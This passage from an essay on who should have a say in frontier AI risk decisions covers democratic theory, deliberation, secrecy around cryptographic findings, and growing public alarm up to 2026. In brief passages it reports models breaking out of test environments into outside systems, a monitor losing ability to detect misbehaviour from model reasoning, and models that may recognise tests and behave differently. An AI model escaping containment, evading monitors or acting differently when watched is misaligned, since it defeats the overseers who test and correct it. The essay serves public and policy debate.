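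The limits of the affected public are also hard to define. If American voters approved a model that could cause a pandemic, people in Kenya would share the danger without a vote. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate such threats, although their current rules cover issues like privacy and consumer safety piecemeal. That duty could protect Kenyans, but it would not give them a say in the decision.

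A global institution might give people a say if governments delegated authority to it. Voters in the European Union elect a parliament, and their national governments appoint members of the European Commission, so even the commissioners' authority comes indirectly from voters. Erman and Furendal accept that this link becomes weak when decisions are several levels removed from daily life. The link is weaker still when a government that delegates authority was never freely elected.

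Who is affected can also depend on the decision itself. A model that runs only on a company's own computers affects fewer people than one whose weights anybody can download, so a company choosing between these options would have to know its decision before it knew whom to ask. It could avoid this circularity by asking everyone whom any option might affect, but for frontier AI that means everyone alive. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, add that the relevant public for a general-purpose model keeps changing as people find new uses for it.

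The people exposed to the risk may include those not yet born. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Nick Bostrom that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. If they had equal votes, they would outnumber the living by more than a million to one, and nobody can consult them. Trustees could speak for them, but someone would have to choose the trustees. Häggström has come to regard appeals to future generations as an impractical detour, since the danger to people now alive is reason enough to act. Similar reasoning seems to apply to who should have a say. Uncertainty about whether to count people a thousand years from now is no reason to leave out those who everyone agrees are exposed.

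Promising to act for humanity does not give a company the authority to decide for it. Erman and Furendal distinguish "democratic agents", which others have authorised to decide on their behalf, from "agents of democracy", which support democratic values such as openness and accountability. The Red Cross became a democratic agent when states gave it a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor how they apply the laws of war. A developer that publishes its test results may be an agent of democracy, but nobody has authorised it to decide what risks other people should bear. The same is true of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose their own successors.

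### Power that nobody can check

Maheshwari and Nyholm offer a different explanation of what is wrong with imposing risk. They draw on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that equates freedom with not living at another person's mercy. Its standard example is an enslaved man whose kind master never interferes with him. The man is still unfree, because his master could interfere at any time. Republicans call this condition domination.

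Suppose people are dominated when someone can endanger them at will and they have no way to prevent or contest it. The managers of a frontier developer can decide to train or release a model that endangers everybody, and the people exposed cannot stop them. On this definition, the managers dominate those people, no matter how careful the managers are.

John Oberdiek explains the wrong differently. He compares imposing a risk to laying traps in someone's way, which leaves that person fewer safe paths. Maheshwari and Nyholm agree that lost options matter, but they think his account doesn't explain what is wrong with one person having the power to decide which paths are safe for another. Their own explanation also covers risks that never turn into harm. If a friend plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep and the gun doesn't fire, you will never notice any loss, but your friend has still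 treated your life as his to gamble with.

Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, makes a similar complaint about a decision that Anthropic took and later reversed. Konwinski faults the company for assuming that the decision was its to make, a problem that the reversal did not fix. The complaint could apply even to an AI system that worked perfectly. Dario Amodei has speculated that AI systems aligned with human values might one day decide how to distribute resources among people. *All Watched Over* (2026) likens such an "AI parent" to a benevolent dictator. Better alignment would make such a system more benevolent, but it would not give anyone the power to overrule it.

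The difficulty is that everyone lives with power they don't personally control. A single voter has almost no influence over a regulator, and perhaps no more than over OpenAI. Republican theorists answer that power need not dominate people who have real means of challenging it. Cohen and Suzor take this idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit and apply it to AI companies. They want affected people to be able to organise, get independent information, and take objections to a body the company doesn't control. Residents who couldn't stop an unsafe power station individually can sometimes do so together if they have their own engineer's report and a right to go to court. In the United States, nobody outside a frontier developer has a comparable way to contest a release.

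The argument applies equally to governments. A president who could order a developer to continue a dangerous training run, with no court or legislature able to intervene, would dominate the public just as the developer does now. The argument therefore supports checks on whoever holds this power, rather than simply transferring it to the state.

### Alignment is not authorisation

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) uses "legitimacy" to mean that people recognise power as rightful, which is closer to public acceptance than to a right to decide. An AI system can pursue the correct goals and still lack legitimacy, because people also want to know who set the goals and by what right. Abiri's precedent is social media, where platforms gave billions of people new ways to speak and organise but still faced a revolt over who had put a few firms in charge of public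 debate.

Abiri thinks companies can only partly fix this by copying public institutions. Meta's Oversight Board, with its written opinions and precedents, can make content moderation less arbitrary, but it cannot justify Meta having so much power over public speech.

As a remedy, Abiri's *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes that the public help write a model's constitution through institutions that already have authority to make law. Those institutions would publish the constitution with their reasons, and developers would have to train and operate their systems according to it. Special AI courts would apply its principles to disputed cases, and their rulings would build up precedent that made vague principles more definite. If a model refused to discuss a lawful protest, for instance, a court could decide whether the refusal fitted the constitution, and the developer would have to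 follow the ruling in similar cases.

Having the public rather than the company write a model's constitution would go further than any consultation does. But a constitution mainly governs how the model behaves, so it would give people much less control over whether a developer trains a more dangerous successor.

People's acceptance of a decision-maker is also an unreliable sign that it has the right to decide. Abiri cites research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that people saw a policy as more legitimate when it was written into law, even when the policy was online censorship and the law protected no rights. A developer could likewise win acceptance with rulebooks and review boards that changed nothing, a danger Abiri calls "legitimacy-washing".

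### Himmelreich: existing institutions and the cost of participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich accepts that AI should be under democratic control, but in *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) he argues against the usual proposals, which would involve more people more deeply in more decisions about AI. He holds that such participation answers no genuine demand for legitimation and duplicates existing governance structures. In his view, it also uses resources in ways that produce injustice, creates moral blind spots of its own, and is the wrong kind of remedy for the injustices that inspired it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

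A serious objection to open participation is that it takes time and money. A nurse with two children can't spend her weekends reading safety frameworks, but a company can pay people to attend every hearing. Open participation may therefore give the most influence to those who already have it. Paying participants and choosing them by lottery would reduce the problem, but a society could do that for only a few of the thousands of decisions that developers make.

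The claim that a public say would duplicate existing oversight is much stronger for some uses of AI than for others. A bank that uses an algorithm to reject loan applicants already answers to regulators and to discrimination law. But no American agency can reject a frontier model, so a public say in its release would duplicate nothing. The lack of such an agency also weakens the claim that the decision to release a model needs no legitimation, at least if a release can put millions of lives at risk. Deciding to take that risk looks more like exercising public power than launching an ordinary product.

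Most of Himmelreich's case concerns how people are involved. None of the arguments from risk, affectedness or domination requires everyone to take part directly, and Erman and Furendal's principle allows an indirect say. A regulator that answered to an elected legislature, gave reasons for its decisions and had to defend them in court could satisfy all of these arguments, and would fit Himmelreich's proposal.

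A defender of the companies could go further and argue that American voters elect Congress, Congress could regulate frontier AI, and its decision not to do so is itself democratic. But a legislature may fail to act because it is deadlocked or has never properly considered the question, and neither amounts to authorising the companies. If Congress debated a licensing law, understood the danger and voted the law down, Americans would have a much weaker complaint that companies were deciding without authority, though people in other countries would have the same complaint as before.

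### Masley: majorities that impose their values

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley worries about how majorities would use a say. He contrasts "pluralist" democracy, which lets people with very different beliefs live together under shared rules, with a "homogenizing" kind that makes everyone live by the majority's values. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim and votes on every new building. The Muslims may never get a mosque, even though everyone has followed the democratic rules.

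Masley sees the same threat in calls to make chatbots represent the public. He argues that a model reflecting the median American's views would express doubt about evolution, and that one reflecting the views of the average person worldwide would repeat many prejudices. He would prefer communities with different outlooks to have their own models. About a quarter of Americans use chatbots every day, and he objects to activists who talk as if those people weren't part of the public.

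Even people who want to share power can find it hard to share it with those they disagree with. In an interview Masley quotes, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman describes a nine-member outside ethics board that Google appointed, which had no power to block anything. One member, the president of a conservative think tank, had made hostile remarks about gay and transgender people, and the campaign against her appointment was so fierce that the board collapsed within about a week. A representative sample of humanity would include many people with views like hers.

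This is a good reason not to let majorities decide most of a model's behaviour, but it doesn't extend to catastrophic risk. The Catholics can ignore the mosque, and a user who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another, but nobody can opt out of a pandemic that an AI system helped to start. Any decision about such a risk therefore imposes some people's values on others, even if the decision is left to the developer. If the developer goes ahead, cautious people must live with the danger. If a majority stops the developer, people who wanted the technology must wait, and some could die of diseases that it would have cured.

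Masley largely accepts this distinction. He thinks existential risks that citizens never agreed to are a legitimate democratic concern about AI, and that people should have a say in them just as they should have a say in whether their neighbours may own nuclear weapons. A majority could still describe anything it dislikes as a threat. Masley thinks opponents of data centres have done this by exaggerating the harm to local people.

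Better voting methods would not be enough to prevent that. Cohen and Suzor note that quadratic voting, which lets people put more weight behind the issues they care most about, does not restrain a majority with strong feelings against a minority. Legal rights can restrain such a majority. A court could require a government to show that a restricted system seriously endangers other people, and could also hear from a minority whose particular danger the majority had overlooked.

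### Naam: many competing AIs

The technologist Ramez Naam fears that attempts to control AI will produce tyranny. His *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026) contrasts a world ruled by one supposedly perfect AI with a "plural" world in which billions of people have access to many competing systems. The plural world would have accidents and abuse, as the printing press and the internet did, but Naam thinks it would avoid the concentration of power, a major cause of the last century's worst catastrophes. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* makes much the same case, though Meta would also profit if its models spread freely.

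Naam adds in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that broad access helps people defend their own computer systems, and that AIs from different developers could check one another. He thinks competition among several companies with closed models already makes a monopoly less likely, and that open weights reduce that risk further. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up hearing family stories about how its government lied to its citizens.

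His argument is strong against a single AI that nobody can correct, but few people who want a public say are asking for that kind of AI. A law that made five competing developers pass the same safety check would leave all five in business and give the public some control over a danger that the developers now manage by themselves.

Naam's plural world would widen access to AI without necessarily giving more people a say in how it is governed. Etzioni, in *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy*, compares AI to a hydroelectric dam: anyone can plug into the grid, as anyone can use a frontier model for $20 a month, but a few owners control the turbines. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes an "oligopoly" of a few AIs from a "fully diluted" world with an enormous number. Naam's hopes depend mostly on something like the diluted world, but today's arrangements look much more like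 the oligopoly.

Competition may even increase the danger most relevant to the argument from imposed risk. If each of ten developers had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that nobody could contain, the combined chance would be nearly 10%. Rival AIs could reduce that chance by catching a dangerous system early, if they did not share its flaws. Naam acknowledges the problem and says he would change his mind if he believed that one AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

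Much of the disagreement is therefore about who has the burden of proof. Naam puts it on those who want to restrict AI, because he thinks the fear of runaway systems rests largely on thought experiments, whereas tyranny has happened many times. Häggström puts it on developers. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and it is hard to see why a product that might endanger people who never bought it should face a lower standard. But Naam is right that restrictions can be dangerous, so a government that wants the power to stop AI development should have to show that courts and voters can keep that power in check.

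One set of estimates lends that requirement some support. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes involving only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because governments can see a company becoming too powerful and stop it. The numbers are largely guesses, as nonplus admits, but the reasoning supports both sides, since governments may be the greater threat and are also the main check on companies.

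Ordinary people have been a check on their rulers because rulers needed them. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* points out that political and military power has always depended on labour, including that of soldiers, police and civil servants. People who can refuse to work or fight have bargaining power. If AI systems could do those jobs, a $20 subscription to an AI service would not replace that power, and a public that had not secured a say by then might have no means of demanding one.

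## Would wider involvement make the decisions better or worse?

People can have a right to share in a decision and still make it badly. Voters might insist on releasing a model that a panel of specialists would have stopped. Insiders can also overlook something that outsiders would have noticed. Which mistake is more likely depends on the kind of question and on how people go about answering it.

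### Technical and value questions in one release

Whether a safeguard will stop a skilled attacker is a technical question, and its answer doesn't depend on what anybody wants, even if nobody knows the answer yet. No test can settle whether the remaining risk is worth the benefit, because that is a question of values. OpenAI had to answer both kinds of question when it released Astra in September 2026.

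Few people outside the field could design the tests used on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or notice that one was badly designed. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers many other tests, including whether users could talk the model out of its rules and whether it obeyed restrictions. OpenAI also tested how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning, and reported that detection had declined substantially.

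The results did not settle how to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited the strongest cybersecurity functions to trusted testers and warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic loosened its safeguards that week because customers had complained about refusals. It released versions of its models that would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60% less often on cybersecurity.

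Engineers can measure how many attacks a stricter filter stops and how much honest work it blocks, but those measurements don't determine how many interrupted security engineers are worth one prevented break-in. Customers can complain or cancel when the filter blocks their work, while a hospital that loses its records to an attacker may not be a customer at all. A company that learns of its mistakes mainly from customers will therefore hear more about excessive caution than about excessive risk. Outsiders could help correct this imbalance even if they knew nothing about filters.

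Values also determine how much evidence is enough. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 99 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and let p be the probability that the model is safe. Releasing it then has an expected harm of 99 × (1 − p), and delaying it has an expected harm of p, so releasing it is better only if p is above 0.99. Someone who thinks an unsafe release would be only nine times as bad should release the model if p is above 0.90. If the tests make it 95% likely that the model is safe, these two people will disagree about releasing it, and they can't settle the disagreement by understanding the tests better.

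Even calling a model "safe" involves choosing which harms count. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a California bill. The Blueprint counted discrimination among the harms that safe systems should avoid, while the bill concentrated on mass casualties and enormous financial damage. A hiring system that rejected qualified women could be safe by the bill's standard and unsafe by the Blueprint's.

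*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) discusses a dispute between Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU had found that Amazon's face-recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the software's confidence threshold too low. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real suspects, so whoever sets it must weigh wrongful arrests against missed ones. *Hard Choices* concludes that a system can be made safe for everyone it affects only if citizens continue to participate and have formal ways to dissent before, during and after such choices.

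### What a technical agenda can miss

In July 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, applied this argument to the whole field of AI safety. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in the journal *Science*, they argued that the field's prevailing technical agenda could not answer critical questions about AI. Governments had begun to put serious money into AI safety, including £100 million for a new British taskforce. Large AI companies said they were investing in it too, but they were also cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. Lazar and Nelson wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people, institutions and incentives around it.

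In an imaginary benefits office, for example, a new model passes every laboratory test and is nearly always right, so the caseworkers gradually stop reading the files and nobody catches the mistakes it does make. The office has become more dangerous, even though the model is no worse than it was in the laboratory. A claimant or a caseworker would probably notice the danger before an engineer did.

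Some technical researchers agree. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) argues to fellow AI researchers that no area of technical work is certain to help humanity, so they need to keep considering how others will apply it. For example, a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably also helps people who give them harmful instructions.

One objection to public involvement is that technical failures need technical specialists. If a model escapes from its test environment through a software flaw, a panel of residents won't find the flaw. Checking specialist work can be almost as hard as doing it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), explains that anyone can confirm some attacks on an encryption scheme by running the code. For subtler results, a computer can check a formal proof, but human experts often still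 have to confirm that the theorem is worded correctly. Similarly, the reasoning in a safety case may be sound while its tests measure the wrong thing.

Lazar has not suggested that public participation could replace technical work, which is the view this reply refutes. In November 2023 he helped organise a meeting at Stanford between safety researchers and specialists in fairness, accountability and transparency, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). According to Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, he afterwards called for deep technical work combined with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power. Another participant, Rishi Bommasani, suggested that people need to see the full development process before they can tell where public involvement would be most useful. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*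 (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges past conflict between the two camps but finds significant overlap in what they want from AI. The remaining dispute is largely about priorities, and it matters most when money or staff are short.

### The jury theorem

According to a much older argument, large groups can also be good at factual questions. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. One answer is correct, and each voter has the same probability of choosing it, independently of the others. If that probability is above one half, the majority vote of a group of three or more is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If the probability is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

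A majority of eleven voters is right when at least six of them are. If each voter is independently right with probability 0.6, the chance that exactly six are right is 462 × 0.6^6 × 0.4^5, or about 22%, where 462 is the number of ways to choose six people from eleven. Adding the chances for seven through eleven brings the total to about 75%. With 101 such voters, it would be about 98%. But if each voter is right with probability only 0.4, the majority is right about 25% of the time with eleven voters and about 2% of the time with 101.

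So the theorem supports asking the public only if the average person is more likely than not to be right. That condition can fail when the intuitive answer is wrong. For example, most people would probably assume that a model which behaves well in tests is safe, but a specialist knows that a model may recognise a test and behave differently outside it.

Condorcet's other condition, independence, is at least as hard to meet. Suppose every voter relies on the developer's test report, which is misleading one time in five. Each voter is right with probability 0.7 when the report is sound and 0.2 when it is misleading. Each voter's overall chance of being right is still 0.6, because 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. But 101 voters reach a correct majority only about 80% of the time, compared with 98% for independent voters. A million voters would do no better, because a misleading report would mislead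 most of them.

A developer's managers have the same problem if they all read one internal report, no matter how many of them hold a veto. Outside researchers who trained in the same small community may have it too. For a technical question, a second source of evidence therefore helps more than adding voters. Astra's system card includes separate evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, and either could in principle have caught an error that OpenAI's staff missed.

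Voters who hear good evidence in a discussion become more likely to be right individually, but they may also start to copy the most confident speaker, which makes their errors less independent. The theorem applies to a value question only if that question has a correct answer. If it doesn't, a vote can show only what most people prefer.

### The argument from diversity

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a large and varied group of ordinary people can make better decisions than a small group of the most able individuals, because the larger group's members see different parts of a problem.

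Part of her case rests on a model that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. Imaginary problem-solvers search for the highest value among 2,000 points on a ring. Each solver has its own set of three step lengths, between 1 and 12, and moves whenever one of those steps leads to a higher value. When one solver gets stuck, the next starts from that point. A team of ten solvers picked at random did better on average than a team of the ten best individuals. The best ones used similar steps, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

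Landemore infers that, since nobody can know in advance which perspective a political problem will require, it is safest to include everyone, or a random sample if the group is too large for a discussion. This is plausible for some questions about AI. For example, a fraud investigator and a teacher know about kinds of deception that a software engineer may never have encountered.

She also relies on the mathematical fact that the squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their estimates. If 10% of attempts to trick a model succeed, and three people guess 4%, 10% and 22%, their average guess is 12% and the group's squared error is 4. The members' average squared error is 60, and the spread, measured as the average squared distance from the group's guess, is 56.

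Different views help when they contain some knowledge that the group lacked, but difference alone is not enough. In the three-person example, diversity appears to have removed nearly all of the error. If a fourth person who knows nothing about the subject then guesses 80%, the spread jumps to 909, the group's guess becomes 29%, and its squared error rises from 4 to 361.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that Hong and Page's theorem has little mathematical content and no bearing on human groups. Its assumptions are generous, since every solver must recognise a better answer on reaching it, and someone in the group must be able to improve on any answer short of the best. People deciding whether to release a model may not agree on what a better answer would be, and perhaps none of them can find a hidden flaw.

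The argument for wider involvement is more convincing for finding problems than for judging them. If a nurse suggests a way that patients might misuse a medical model, specialists can test her suggestion, and a bad one takes up little of their time. This is a reason to consult widely while a developer is still choosing its tests, but a much weaker reason to hold a public vote on whether the model passed.

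### Speed

OpenAI began selling Astra less than five weeks after it first suspected that Astra was critically dangerous. A public panel that started work on the day of the first warning would have been very unlikely to find its members, brief them and hear evidence in that time.

Some public deliberation takes far longer. In *Voices in the Code* (2022), David Robinson describes how Americans revised the algorithm that ranks patients for donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate, and one of their proposals favoured patients who would gain the most years of life, which disadvantaged older patients. Patients and donors' families brought other ideas of fairness. The participants eventually reached a compromise that most of them could accept, but it took about ten years, more than twice as long as ChatGPT has existed.

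The delay matters less if people deliberate before a decision becomes urgent. OpenAI had written its Critical threshold long before any model reached it. A panel could have considered then how much honest work it was reasonable to interrupt to stop an attack, and could have set conditions for any model that crossed the threshold. Specialists would then have needed only to decide whether Astra met those conditions. Hospitals do something similar when they agree before an epidemic how to share out scarce ventilators.

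Rules made in advance may not fit a danger nobody foresaw, so someone would still need the power to act quickly and explain later. Waiting also delays the benefits of a new model, and some fear it would let less careful rivals gain ground. A panel should weigh those losses too, but they are a poor reason for the company not to consult the panel on a question it could have raised a year earlier.

### Facts that are dangerous to publish

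Some decisions depend on information that would help an attacker. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies did not disclose the algorithms, the methods or the exact dates of discovery. They described the weaknesses as flaws in the underlying mathematics that posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

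Withholding the methods made sense because banks and hospitals cannot replace their encryption quickly. Even the two companies, which knew about the problem before almost anyone else, do not expect to finish switching their own systems until the first half of 2027. Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Those attacks threatened no system in use, so publishing them let other cryptographers check the work at little risk.

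Outside experts can sometimes check a secret finding as well. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the December discovery was new and valid. His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. His confirmation gave the public some assurance, but only from another government agency, and he referred questions about the secrecy back to the US National Security Agency (NSA).

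The secrecy also had disadvantages. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that officials and companies had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. An attacker can copy encrypted files now and read them once a method becomes available, so an organisation whose records must stay private for decades would have benefited from starting its switch to new encryption a few months earlier. The NSA may also have mixed motives. It breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so a weakness that nobody else knows about can be valuable to it.

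The agency did more than control what the companies published. According to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, although VandeHei found it unclear whether all three had. The NSA is now considering whether to require people in the industry to hold security clearances for sensitive work of this kind and to show the agency any significant finding first.

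Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that modern cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She has a stake in the question because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. But two companies had just found weaknesses separately, which makes it more plausible that others will too. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials fear instead that China could steal the American work. A pause makes more sense if theft is more likely than rediscovery.

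The public can help write the rules for secrecy without learning the secret. Security researchers, for example, often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and everyone knows the deadline in advance. Sam Altman said on a podcast that deciding "who sees what when" in code-breaking research was properly the government's job. If an agency made those decisions, a legislature could limit how long it may keep a dangerous finding from the people it endangers, and require a judge or a committee with security clearance to approve any extension.

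Such rules would be even more useful for the NSA's reviews of unreleased models. VandeHei reports, without naming his sources, that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". Congress has given no agency that power, so the companies presumably agree to these requests or fear what would happen if they refused. VandeHei thinks the government has handled the encryption problem well, and it may have judged the models well too, but outsiders can't tell. Publishing the number of models rejected, and the general kind of danger in each case, would probably help an attacker very little.

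### Polarisation and capture

Public debate can also make people worse at judging evidence. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed this in a 2013 experiment with more than a thousand Americans. Some participants saw results from a trial of a skin cream, and others saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers usually read the skin-cream results correctly, but with the gun ban they did much better when the correct answer suited their politics. If AI safety became a matter of party loyalty, people with a good grasp of statistics could still misread a test report, and there is no obvious reason why experts would be immune.

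Discussion among like-minded people can move them further from those who disagree with them. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups from two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, discuss climate change and other disputed subjects with people from their own city. The liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. In 2019 the political scientists James Fishkin and Larry Diamond gathered about 500 voters of all parties near Dallas for a long weekend, with balanced briefing papers and trained moderators. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. Who takes part and what they read beforehand seem to matter more than whether people deliberate at all.

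Interested parties can also influence those conditions. An organisation that chooses the witnesses or the vocabulary can steer a discussion without telling anyone what to think. Wang argues that terms such as "cold war" and "catastrophic risk" primarily serve particular commercial and political interests and shut down a fuller debate about safety. The criticism of "catastrophic risk" seems too harsh, because the term also describes a danger that many independent researchers take seriously. But a panel whose briefing papers mentioned only a race with China would probably reach different conclusions from one that also heard about discrimination.

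Special interests can also capture decisions made without outside involvement. When OpenAI and Anthropic chose their safeguards in September, both were preparing to sell shares to investors who wanted growth. Lobbyists can also win over a few officials more easily than several hundred people chosen by lottery, whose names aren't known in advance, although the people who write briefing papers for such a group are easier to identify.

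## How public attention to AI risk grew

Until late 2022, mainly researchers and science fiction readers knew of the idea that AI might escape human control or kill large numbers of people, and people rarely demand a say in a danger they have never heard of. By the end of 2026, about a thousand people had marched to Downing Street over it, and the British prime minister was urging other governments to act.

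Public attention to AI risk grew through a series of developments, each of which made the next more likely. Hundreds of millions of people tried AI products and saw how fast they improved, which made warnings about them easier to believe. Well-known scientists gave those warnings first, and staff at AI companies joined them later. Journalists reported the warnings to people who don't follow technology, campaigners recruited some of those people, and politicians began to respond.

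### The letters of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million users about two months later. In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The signatories asked all developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk were among the first to sign, and more than 30,000 people eventually joined them. No leading developer stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

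In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI and who had left Google weeks earlier to speak more freely. The statement was probably easy to sign because it didn't commit anyone to specific action, such as changing how their company trained its models.

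The warnings of 2023 had little visible effect on the companies, but they turned a few readers into campaigners. One was John Sherman, a television producer in Baltimore who knew nothing about AI until he read a *TIME* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected an overly powerful AI to kill everyone on Earth. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Sherman now runs a non-profit that explains the danger to people outside the field.

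### A forecast and a proposed ban

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*. It describes, almost month by month, a scenario in which companies automate AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one ending, the United States and China race each other and the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the leading American company slows down and keeps control of its systems, which leaves a small committee with enormous power. US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it.

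In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They had long treated persuading the public as a distraction from research.

The Future of Life Institute organised another appeal in October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama; and Prince Harry. The statement soon had more than 100,000 signatories. The heads of the leading developers, who had signed the one-sentence statement in 2023, did not sign this one.

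The second condition was new because it would let the public withhold permission even if every scientist were satisfied. But the statement did not specify how to determine whether public support was strong enough, and a company with a favourable poll could presumably argue that it was.

### The summer of 2026

For three years, warnings about AI had mostly concerned systems that did not yet exist. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then disclosed three cases of its own. Hall (2026) recounts in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Anthropic at first attributed these cases more to operational failures than to alignment failures, because someone had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. After finding a fourth case in September, the company put more of the blame on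 its models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

By 28 July, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a joint appeal (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The total later reached 1,171. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they explained that their companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. Every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and there was no way to slow everyone at once. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop one.

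The request was for the ability to slow AI development, so an employee who favoured full speed for the present could have signed it. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a report distributed by CNN and published by ABC7 Los Angeles, presented it as a demand to slow down immediately. Still, the signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, so journalists could no longer describe the worry as one felt only by outsiders.

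### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

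Coxon's warning drew a far larger response than any earlier one. Two days later, his first post had more than 150 million views (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*), and another post in the thread had 24.1 million (Zeteo, 2026, *The AI Apocalypse?*). X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so each post reached fewer people than it had views, and some of them scrolled past. The singer Sheryl Crow told her followers to take him seriously. Forlini, who covers AI for *Fortune*, noted that this was the first such warning to reach her group chat with reporters who cover other subjects.

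Less than 90 minutes after Coxon's post about what AI's builders believed, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. His reply had 40.2 million views by 10 September. It is much harder for a company to dismiss a senior employee who is staying as disgruntled than a researcher who has just quit.

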